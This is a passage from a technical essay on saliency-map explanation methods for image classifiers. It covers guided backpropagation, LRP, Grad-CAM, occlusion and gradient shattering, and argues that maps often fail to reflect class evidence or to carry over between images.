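For the gradient, the first factor is the average of $v$ itself, which is zero. Adding up the overlapping patches gives back the image. This assumes that all patches have about the same overall brightness, because the formula divides each patch by its length. If they don't, the result is closer to a copy of the photograph with its dark areas brightened.

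Small filters help guided backpropagation redraw the image, because fewer filters are needed when each has fewer weights. For 3 by 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. When they instead connected every hidden unit to the whole image, guided backpropagation produced only noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller photograph, the picture was worse than that from a convolutional network with 64 filters. DeconvNet gives noise in the basic random network, but it starts to redraw the image when the network has max pooling, because the switches usually point to units that were on.

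The theorem does not apply directly to trained networks, which are the more important case, so Nie and colleagues tested VGG-16, a widely used classifier with 16 layers of weights, trained on ImageNet. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed when they replaced the top class with one chosen at random. Across 10,000 photographs, the average distance between the maps for two random classes was much larger with the plain gradient than with the other two methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but left the other two almost the same.

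Their explanation is that trained filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later layers remove more of the background, leaving a partial copy of the photograph. A viewer can learn something about the convolutional layers from this filtering, and a simple edge detector does not remove the background in the same way. But the filtering does little to distinguish one class from another.

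Nie and colleagues attribute this to the first fully connected layer, the first layer in which each unit takes input from the whole grid. They argue that a backward pass from any unit in this layer produces nearly the same map, so changing the class only changes the proportions in which these maps are mixed. They support this by showing that the weights of two units in the layer have very similar histograms. This is weak evidence, much less convincing than the direct comparison of maps, because the same weights in a different order would have the same histogram.

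### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from layer to layer, so that the pixel values add up to the score. They define LRP by this requirement rather than by one formula, which leaves room for many versions. The basic one divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

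$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ is the relevance that unit $k$ has already received. The result is a signed value for every pixel.

Suppose a unit with relevance 2 received contributions of 3 and −1 from two inputs. The contributions add up to 2, so the inputs receive 3 and −1. If the contributions were 3 and −2.9, however, the formula would divide by 0.1 and assign 60 and −58. Researchers have two main remedies for such blow-ups. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

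$$R_i = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{[a_i w_{ik}]^+}{\sum_h [a_h w_{hk}]^+} - \beta\, \frac{[a_i w_{ik}]^-}{\sum_h [a_h w_{hk}]^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ and $[\cdot]^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts. In the first example, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ give 4 and −2. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, a choice known as the $z^+$-rule, the inputs receive 2 and 0. All these answers add up to 2, so the conservation requirement cannot decide between them, just as completeness left several attributions open for path methods.

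Practitioners often mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue scans, used the ε-rule for the final classification layer and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. The choice of rule greatly affects the map. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the basic rule gives the same speckled map as gradient times input. The $z^+$-rule produces smooth, attractive maps, but they can fail to depend on the class being explained.

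### How later layers drop out of the map

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain this loss by writing each backward step as a matrix. Under the $z^+$-rule, every entry of the matrix is zero or positive, because it is the share of one unit's relevance that goes to one of its inputs. The map is then a long product of such matrices applied to the relevance at the output:

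$$R^{(0)} = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, R^{(n)}$$

Suppose each layer has only two units, and each unit sends 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 25% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the split after one layer is (0.75, 0.25), and if it starts on the second, the split is (0.25, 0.75). After five layers the two splits are about (0.516, 0.484) and (0.484, 0.516). After ten they are (0.5005, 0.4995) and (0.4995, 0.5005), which are too close for anyone to tell from a heatmap where the relevance started.

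Sixt and colleagues prove this for non-negative matrices in general. The columns of such a matrix span a cone, and every output is a non-negative mixture of the columns, so it stays inside the cone. Multiplying by further matrices narrows the cone until it is a single direction. The product has then become a rank-1 matrix, $c\gamma^T$, which turns any input $v$ into a multiple of the same vector $c$:

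$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma \cdot v)\, c$$

The later layers determine whether the classifier outputs "cat" or "dog", but they can change the saliency map only by a constant factor, which rescaling the map for display removes.

The theorem does not cover some cases, such as matrices whose columns are at right angles in the limit, and it strictly applies only to infinitely many layers. But in simulations of a matrix chain shaped like VGG-16, the product of non-negative random matrices converged to a single direction, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convergence should be slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, because each unit passes relevance only to its neighbourhood.

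Negative entries can prevent the collapse. For example, a layer that sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 1) keeps the two vectors at right angles no matter how many times it repeats.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, the 50-layer ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Three of their results stand out:

- They compared each map for the correct class with one for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images are, patch by patch. For the methods that converge, the SSIM was very close to 1. For the others, it was between 0.4 and 0.8.
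- They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and propagated both backwards. With nearly all the modified rules, the two results ended up pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. For the $z^+$-rule this happened even in the six-layer network.
- On a photograph with a cat and a dog, the $z^+$-rule maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

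The common setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ also converged. A stronger negative part, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisier maps. This suggests that some of the noise people dislike carries information about the class.

The plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion do not have this problem, because they use either true gradients or only the network's inputs and outputs. Of the modified rules tested, only Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT avoided it. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the collapse.

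Mixing LRP rules, as the tissue study did, solves only part of the problem. In VGG-16, using the basic rule for the fully connected layers let the class change how bright each region was, but the fine detail within a region stayed the same. In ResNet-50, which has just one fully connected layer, the mixture still converged.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed this because common test photographs contain a single object, so nobody asks for a map for a second one. They also acknowledge that the loss may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where low-level features are predictive and there is no other object to confuse with the disease.

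The argument does not cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues regard this as a different failure and defer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes one explanation for both failures. It shows that guided backpropagation and the $z^+$-rule each remove terms that would make the signal less aligned with the layer's activations, so the result aligns with the input. In a random network with one hidden layer, all rules of this kind approximately return the image, which makes the result of Nie and colleagues a special case.

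Both accounts predict that these maps will change little when the later layers' weights are randomised, and experiments have largely confirmed this. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list modified backward rules as a known cause of failure in such tests. However, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels, and finds that this distribution can differ clearly between a trained and a randomised network even when their heatmaps look alike. At least some information about the weights therefore survives the backward pass and is lost only when the paths are summed to give each pixel its value.

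### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Channels there respond to relatively complex patterns and still have a position in the image, which the fully connected layers above them discard. Grad-CAM first gives each channel $k$ a weight for class $c$, the average gradient of the class score over the channel's grid:

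$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

where $A_{ij}^k$ is the channel's value in cell $(i, j)$ and $Z$ is the number of cells. It then adds up the channels with these weights and removes negative totals:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Bigr)$$

For example, one channel might respond to whiskers and another to wheels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for "cat". A cell over the cat's face, with channel values of 4 and 3, gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A cell over a parked car, with values of 0 and 5, gets −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The map therefore shows only evidence for the class and doesn't distinguish evidence against it from no evidence.

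This calculation is nearly exact in networks where the last convolutional layer leads straight to an average over the grid and then to one weighted sum per class. The channel weights are then the network's own output weights, up to a constant, and are the same for every photograph. The weighted channels, before the ReLU, add up to the class score apart from any bias. In other networks, the weights are slopes at this particular image, so they can differ for another photograph of a cat.

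Grad-CAM's output for VGG-16 is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software smoothly enlarges to the size of the photograph. Each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but its value depends on a larger area. For ResNet-50, the grid is only 7 by 7. The smooth blobs in a published Grad-CAM figure therefore come from at most a couple of hundred numbers, and the enlargement creates their outlines.

Averaging the gradient over the grid also loses information. If a channel has the values 3 and 1 in two cells and gradients of 1 and −1, its average gradient is 0 and Grad-CAM ignores it. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each value by its own gradient and would get 3 and −1. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that averaging treats a channel as equally relevant everywhere, which is a poor assumption for a small lesion in a large scan. The grid also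 limits precision, since a tumour that covers 4% of a scan takes up about two cells of a 7 by 7 grid. Their method adds finer maps from earlier layers. This raised the share of maps whose brightest point hit the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

Coarse maps can still locate objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes from Grad-CAM maps of VGG-16, 56.5% of the boxes for the top predicted class were wrong, compared with 61.1% for boxes from plain gradients. Grad-CAM maps also differ between classes, highlighting the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog".

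To recover the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the stretched Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. They showed 43 online workers maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. With guided backpropagation alone, they were right 44% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

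Grad-CAM selects a region that depends on the class, and guided backpropagation adds fine detail that barely depends on it. Selvaraju and colleagues note that their combined map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat's stripes, which they consider important for recognising this kind of cat. The stripes may be important, but they would probably appear in the map anyway because they are strong edges inside the selected region.

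Grad-CAM maps can also stay the same when the network's answer changes. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM still highlighted the dog for "boxer" and the cat for "tiger cat", although the probability of both classes was now almost zero. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, whereas Nie and colleagues took the unchanged maps of their altered panda as a sign that guided backpropagation does not depend on the network's decision. The robustness reading is easier to defend for Grad-CAM, because its maps differ between classes. But a reader could not tell from the "tiger cat" map alone that the network no longer recognised the cat.

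### Occlusion and the case for the cleaner maps

Occlusion tests the network directly. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A large drop means that the covered region mattered:

$$M_c(r) = P_c(x) - P_c(x \text{ with region } r \text{ covered})$$

The map has one value for each position of the square, and the square's size limits the detail. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224 by 224 pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 625 runs of the network and gives a 25 by 25 map.

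In one of their photographs, covering a Pomeranian's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still visible. They also recorded how the square changed the activation of the most active channel in the last convolutional layer. In a photograph of a car, this channel responded most to the lettering, but the class probability depended most on a wheel. In another photograph, the channel responded most to faces, while the class probability depended most on a dog. An accurate picture of what activates one channel can therefore be a bad guide to the classifier's decision, which depends on many channels.

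Defenders of the modified backward rules also cite deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring pixels. Zheng and colleagues report that these methods do very well on such tests and have helped to detect spurious correlations. Binder and colleagues found that deletion tests rank the methods differently from tests that randomise the weights. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information from the image the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. On this reading, a redrawn image is useful because it leaves out the information the network did not use.

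This defence is reasonable if the question is which parts of a photograph got through the network's filters, but weaker if the question is why the network chose one class over another. In a photograph of a single dog, a map that highlights the dog and not the lawn will pass the test for "dog" because removing the dog removes the evidence, so the map could pass without containing any information about the class. A photograph with a dog and a cat is a harder test, because a map that highlights both animals for either class cannot identify the pixels whose removal would lower one score without changing the other.

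Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps with occlusion results on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL, a collection in which many pictures contain several objects. They used rank correlation, which measures from −1 to 1 how similarly two maps order the pixels. Guided backpropagation scored 0.168, Grad-CAM 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261. The two class-sensitive maps, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, agreed better with occlusion. Adding fine detail from guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM made almost no difference, though a test with large patches could hardly measure the benefit of such detail. Even the best correlation is low, so none of these maps is a good substitute for covering part of the image and running the network again.

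## Why a map computed on one image does not carry over to another

A ReLU network treats each image as a linear classifier would, by adding up the pixels with certain weights, but the weights depend on the image. A gradient map shows the weights for one image, so it can be exact for that image and still be wrong for another, which usually has different weights.

### One linear classifier per activation pattern

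When an image passes through the network, every ReLU is either on or off. One that is on multiplies its value by 1, and one that is off multiplies it by 0. With two hidden layers, the class score is

$$S(x) = v^\top D_2 \bigl( V_2 D_1 (V_1 x + c_1) + c_2 \bigr)$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ hold the weights of the hidden layers, $v$ the output weights, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the biases. The matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ have only ones and zeros on their diagonals and record the activation pattern. For a fixed pattern, everything in the formula except $x$ is constant, so it multiplies out to

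$$S(x) = W(x) \cdot x + b(x), \qquad W(x) = v^\top D_2 V_2 D_1 V_1$$

where $b(x)$ collects the contributions of the biases. $W(x)$ has one number per pixel value and is the gradient of the score, so it is the gradient map before anyone takes absolute values. Deeper networks just add more factors of the same kind. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe such a network as choosing from a set of linear maps according to the input.

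Images that share an activation pattern form a region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that these regions are convex, so if two images share a pattern, every blend of the two shares it as well. The same map applies to every image in a region, because the same $W$ and $b$ give the exact score of each one. A linear classifier has a single region, so its map is the same for every image.

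Real images seldom share a region. Sattelberg and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST digits, the smallest with 128 hidden units, and report that even for simple networks, fewer than 1% of the images share a region. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions on a plane through the origin and two MNIST digits and found roughly half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 regions for a network with 60 units. They call this surprisingly few because the theoretical maximum grows exponentially with depth, but it is still many regions for a plane drawn through two digits.

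Neighbouring regions almost always have different gradients, as *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) explains, but the difference may be tiny. In a network with one hidden layer, suppose unit $k$ has input weights $w_k$ and output weight $v_k$. The maps of two images $x$ and $x'$ then differ by

$$W(x) - W(x') = \sum_{k \text{ on only for } x} v_k w_k \;-\; \sum_{k \text{ on only for } x'} v_k w_k$$

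Units that are on for both images cancel out when one map is subtracted from the other. If only 3 of 1,000 units switch on or off between the images, the maps will probably look the same, even though the images are in different regions. Counting regions therefore exaggerates how much the maps differ. The difference depends on how many units switch between the two photographs and how much those units affect the classifier's output.

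### Opposite maps for the same score

In the two-pixel contrast detector, image A has the values (0.9, 0.1), a score of 0.8 and a gradient of (1, −1). For an image B with the values (0.1, 0.9), the first ReLU turns off and the second turns on. The score is still 0.8, but the gradient is now (−1, 1). Applying A's weights to B would give a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

The map of image A also fits other networks, which treat image B quite differently:

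| Network | Score on A | Gradient on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | 0.8 | (1, −1) | 0.8 |
| One-sided edge detector, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.8 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Linear classifier, $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.8 | (1, −1) | −0.8 |

The map is the same for all three networks because they compute the same function whenever the first pixel is brighter than the second. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives all three the same attribution on image A, (0.9, −0.1).

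Averaging the maps of A and B does not reveal what they have in common. The average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0), which suggests that the contrast detector ignores both pixels. Taking absolute values first gives (1, 1) for each image and for the average. This version does transfer from A to B, but it cannot distinguish the contrast detector from a network that computes the total brightness, $x_1 + x_2$, which has the same map.

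Averaging gradient times input is more misleading. For the contrast detector, the attributions are (0.9, −0.1) for A and (−0.1, 0.9) for B, which average to (0.4, 0.4). A brightness detector with the score $0.8(x_1 + x_2)$ has attributions (0.72, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.72), which also average to (0.4, 0.4). The two networks' scores also match on both images. But for a white image, (1, 1), the contrast detector's score is 0 and the brightness detector's is 1.6.

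In both images, the contrast detector's gradient is 1 for the brighter pixel and −1 for the darker one. Nobody could establish this rule from image A alone, because the brighter pixel there is also the first pixel, so the gradient might depend on position instead. Image B rules that out because its brighter pixel is not the first.

The other kinds of map depend on the image too. Integrated gradients averages $W$ over the regions between the baseline and the image, and SmoothGrad averages it over the regions around the image. Grad-CAM is a partial exception, because in some networks its channel weights are the same for every photograph, but the channels still respond differently to each one.

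### How fast the gradients drift apart

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how similar a deep network's gradients are for two inputs, to try to explain why such networks are hard to train. They treated the gradient as a sum over paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every unit along it is on. In a network with random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the two gradients are similar only to the extent that the inputs activate the same paths.

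Suppose each input turns on half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. A path through $L$ layers is then active for one input with probability $1/2^L$ and for both with probability $1/4^L$. Dividing the second by the first gives the correlation between the gradients:

$$\frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

This is 0.5 for one layer and about 0.001 for ten. Balduzzi and colleagues call the effect shattering.

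Gradients shatter much more slowly with depth in networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. When batch normalisation also rescales the values in each layer, the correlation falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the size of each layer's contribution. For 100 layers, the calculated correlation is 0.7 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.1 when $\beta = 1$. ResNets have skip connections, so their maps should be more alike from image to image than those of an equally deep plain network.

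The experiments by Balduzzi and colleagues are consistent with this. They fed 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2 to networks with a single input. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one number to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, so that even neighbouring inputs had unrelated gradients. They then compared the gradients for 256 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. Two-layer convolutional networks showed groups of similar gradients, which disappeared quickly with depth in plain networks but were still apparent in a 50-layer ResNet. The average gradient over the photographs also shrank with depth relative to their spread, much faster in the plain networks, because the gradients cancelled as they did between images A and B.

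These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. Their assumption about shared units also depends on batch normalisation. Without it, most units in the late layers of a very deep plain network were either on for every input or off for every input, which would keep the gradients much more alike. The formula therefore explains how maps for different images can become less alike, but $1/2^L$ is not a sound estimate for a trained classifier.

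The MNIST study by Sattelberg and colleagues is more informative about trained networks. For each of the ten digit scores, they collected the gradient and the constant $b$ for every training image, grouped similar ones and averaged each group. They then classified the test images again, replacing each image's own gradient and $b$ with the closest group average. With one group, every image gets the same average map.

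| Network | Original accuracy | 1 group | 10 groups | 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 96.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 95.5% |
| Small convolutional network | 98.1% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 97.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.1% | 9.7% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 93.8% |

The average map is a decent classifier for the shallow network, which evidently behaves much like a linear one. The map is no better than random guessing among the ten digits for Inception and only slightly better for ResNet, even though handwritten digits vary far less than photographs.

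The third column supports transfer. Ten average maps per digit score recover almost all of Inception's accuracy, so the maps of different images must have a good deal in common. But choosing the right average requires the test image's own gradient, which can only be computed by running the network on that image. The choice may also reveal the classification, because if the ten groups roughly correspond to the ten digits, picking the group for "images of a 4" already identifies the digit. The result is therefore stronger evidence that maps fall into groups than that the map of one "4" can predict the score of another.

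A map can also be highly reproducible across training runs without transferring to another image. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studied networks that rate how authentic an image looks, and trained each architecture ten times from different random starting points. It used LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses, to produce the maps. For the same image, maps from different training runs had an average correlation of about 0.85. This suggests that random starting weights have little effect on the map for a given image, but it doesn't measure whether that map applies to a different image.

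### When the object moves

In an ideal network, the bright patch on the map would move exactly as far as the object does, so the old map would no longer fit. In real networks, sliding filters do not make the final answer independent of position, as *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) points out. Even the channels may not shift exactly with the image, because pooling and similar steps skip positions. The explanation method can cause further errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) tested classifiers whose output stayed the same under a given transformation, and some methods still produced maps that did not follow the input. Methods that use a baseline can correct this by choosing one that the transformation leaves unchanged, such as a black image for shifts rather than a fixed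 pattern of noise.

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how flipping a photograph from left to right changes which parts of it are important to a classifier. They tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, on 100 of the ImageNet classes. To find the important parts, they added regions one at a time until the network was confident of its answer. The overlap between the regions chosen before and after the flip scored 0.14 for one network and 0.15 for a larger one. These scores are low for two versions of the same photograph, but 0.14 does not mean that only 14% of the area matched, because the score includes a penalty for large selections and the first network's selections covered 55% of the image on average. In another example, shifting a picture of a motorcycle moved the highlighted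 area from the motorcycle to the road.

Some of this instability may come from the search for regions, which can take a different route after a small change. But when Jiao and colleagues retrained the smaller network to rely on corresponding regions before and after a transformation, the overlap score rose to 0.27 and accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.6% to 93.3%. This suggests that the network itself probably caused much of the inconsistency. Two different photographs of motorcycles have much less in common than a photograph and its mirror image, so their maps are unlikely to agree better.

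### From one pair of ears to ears in general

Transfer by content is more plausible, but it requires a step that the map does not supply. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) notes that a saliency map indicates which pixels are influential but not what they represent. A person looks at the bright patch and decides that it means "ears". "Pointed shapes", "fur against a light background" and "the top of the object" may fit the same patch equally well, just as "the brighter pixel" and "the first pixel" both fit image A. Finding out which description is right requires photographs that fit some of them but not others, such as one of a cat lying on its back.

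A single map can also miss a feature that matters to the classifier because the photograph doesn't contain it. Hinns and Martens mention that about 20% of the horse pictures in the PASCAL training set carried a watermark, which classifiers learned to use as a shortcut. A randomly chosen horse picture from that set has about an 80% chance of having no watermark, and then even a perfect map could not reveal the shortcut. It takes 14 randomly chosen pictures to have about a 95% chance that at least one has a watermark. Even when a picture has one, the map may not always highlight it.

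Comparing the brightness of the ears across saliency maps assumes that equal saliency values in two images mean similar importance. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) lists this assumption and considers global conclusions questionable without it. Gradients can violate it. In the saturated network from earlier, whose score rises until the input reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient is 1 at an input of 0.5 and 0 at an input of 2. If the input measured how clearly the ears are visible, the ears would be bright in the map of a photograph where they are half hidden and dark in the map of one where they are obvious.

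One reasonable test of an explanation is whether it recurs in images that were not used to produce it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies this test to explanations made of named concepts instead of pixels. It takes all the images on which a model shows a certain behaviour, such as a particular misclassification, splits them at random into two halves and measures the overlap between the most frequent explanations in each half. Someone who believes that a classifier relies on ears could run the same test on saliency maps if they also labelled what the bright pixels show.

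### From a map to a prediction

Even if saliency maps highlight the ears in most cat photographs, they don't show whether the classifier would still output "cat" if a hat covered the ears. A gradient is reliable only until the first unit switches on or off, and a hat is a large enough change that it may switch many.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that this worry is justified for methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that when features do not interact, each one gets the attribution it would have on its own. These methods include integrated gradients and the popular SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a feature's average effect over every order of adding the features. For moderately rich classes of model, such attributions do not guarantee that a user can predict the model's response to a changed input better than by random guessing. The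 three two-pixel networks illustrate the difficulty, since they have identical attributions on image A but three different scores on image B.

Strong assumptions about the training method or the data could rule out the awkward alternatives in the theorem. For some cues, it may well be true that networks trained on millions of photographs rarely behave like those cases, but then the conclusion depends largely on that assumption, which needs its own evidence. The theorem also doesn't establish how well people guess in practice.

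People who interpret saliency maps often make no testable prediction. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed the use of these maps for agents that learn to play video games. In one interpretation it found, an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend treating such intuitions as a starting point for hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

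For the cat classifier, a suitable hypothesis might be that covering the ears lowers the cat score more than covering an equal area of fur in at least 80% of new cat photographs. A researcher could form this hypothesis from a map, but would have to test it by altering the new photographs and running the network on them. If the hypothesis passes the test, the evidence for it comes from the altered photographs, and the original map is no longer needed.

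### Pixel patterns that work on almost every image

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest evidence against the argument so far. It shows that adding the same faint pattern, pixel by pixel, to every photograph can change a classifier's answer for most of them. No such pattern could be this faint if the weights of different images had nothing in common.

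The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training photographs. Whenever the pattern fails to change the network's answer for a photograph, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does so. It then shrinks the pattern to keep it within a fixed limit. In one version, no pixel value could change by more than 10, on a scale that runs to about 250. Patterns made from 10,000 photographs changed the answers of six networks for 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs. For one of the networks, a pattern made from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed the answer for more than 30% of new images.

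Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this by the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's answer changes. The smallest change that takes an image across the boundary meets it at a right angle. The direction of this change is the gradient of the difference between the two competing class scores at that point, so it is closely related to a gradient map. For a linear classifier with two classes, the direction is the same for every image, apart from its sign. For CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, the directions varied between images but lay mostly near a small subspace. A change in a random direction within a 100-dimensional subspace altered the answer for 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an equally large change in a completely random direction.

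Saliency maps can look unrelated and still share a useful direction. Suppose every map has length 1 and includes the same component of length 0.1, while the rest varies independently from image to image. Two such maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is too small to notice. The shared component has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with each map, while a random direction across about 150,000 pixel values typically has one of only 0.0026. A change along the shared component therefore affects every score about 40 times as strongly as a random change of the same size.

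Universal perturbations show that something does transfer by position, but the shared part is hard to find from one image's map. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried adding a perturbation computed for one randomly chosen image to the others. In one version, the perturbation was a step along the signs of that image's gradient, which comes close to directly testing whether a gradient map carries over. At comparable sizes, both the single-image perturbation and the sum of the perturbations for many images changed far fewer of the classifier's answers than the universal perturbation did.

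There is also no single universal pattern. When the algorithm went through the photographs in a different order, it produced different patterns, with cosine similarities of at most 0.1. The patterns mostly push photographs towards a few labels. This is a real fact about the classifier and useful to an attacker, but it doesn't explain the role of features such as ears or wheels, which people hope to learn from a heatmap.

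### Robust networks and aligned images

Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks may have gradients that are easier to compare. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) notes that these networks suppress many of the less sensitive regions of an image. If the remaining gradient falls mainly on the object, it should be easier to see what kind of content matters, but the gradient would still move when the object moves. The paper also compares different networks on the same image, so it does not establish that a robust network has similar maps for two photographs.

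Aligning the images restores transfer by position more directly, as the fixed white marker did in Birchfield's experiment. Medical scans can be nearly aligned because the same organ appears in roughly the same place in each. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use cropped faces, frontal chest X-rays and brain scans matched to an atlas of 95 regions. They rank the regions of each image by importance and take each region's median rank over all the test images. They state that the images must be approximately aligned for this, so that each region covers the same anatomy in every image.

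Aligning medical images makes positions comparable across patients, so it makes sense to ask whether a classifier generally relies on the lower left lung. Answering that still takes many maps, and a region's median rank across them can hide a minority of patients for whom another region was decisive. Activation patterns can also differ between perfectly aligned images, for example when a tumour appears in different places in two brains.

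Cropping photographs to the object is a weaker form of alignment. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) cropped pictures around each detected object and averaged the maps for each category. The upper body stood out in the average for people, while the average for giraffes showed whole animals facing left and right at once.

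## Evidence spread over many pixels and many channels

A saliency map can hide how a network works even on the image it explains. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Evidence for a class consists of patterns, over many pixels in the image and over many channels inside the network.
2. A saliency map gives each pixel a single number.
3. The map can therefore show where the evidence lies, but not what the network detected there or how the parts combined into a score.

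Step 1 is a claim about real networks that researchers have tested in several ways, and step 2 is true by definition. Step 3 doesn't strictly follow from them, because a list of numbers can also describe a pattern. But a very small example shows what such a list can leave out.

### Two rules with the same map

Suppose two networks score a two-pixel image by different rules:

$$\text{Rule 1: } S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5) \qquad \text{Rule 2: } S = 0.25\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2$$

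Rule 1 is close to a logical AND, since one white pixel alone produces no score. Rule 2 adds up the evidence. On a white image, (1, 1), both scores are 0.5.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives (0.25, 0.25) for both rules. Rule 2 is linear, so each attribution is the weight times the pixel value. Under rule 1, the ReLU stays off until the pixels reach three quarters of full brightness. The gradient is (0, 0) before that point and (1, 1) after it, so it averages 0.25 for each pixel.

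| | Score on (1, 1) | Attributions on (1, 1) | Score on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
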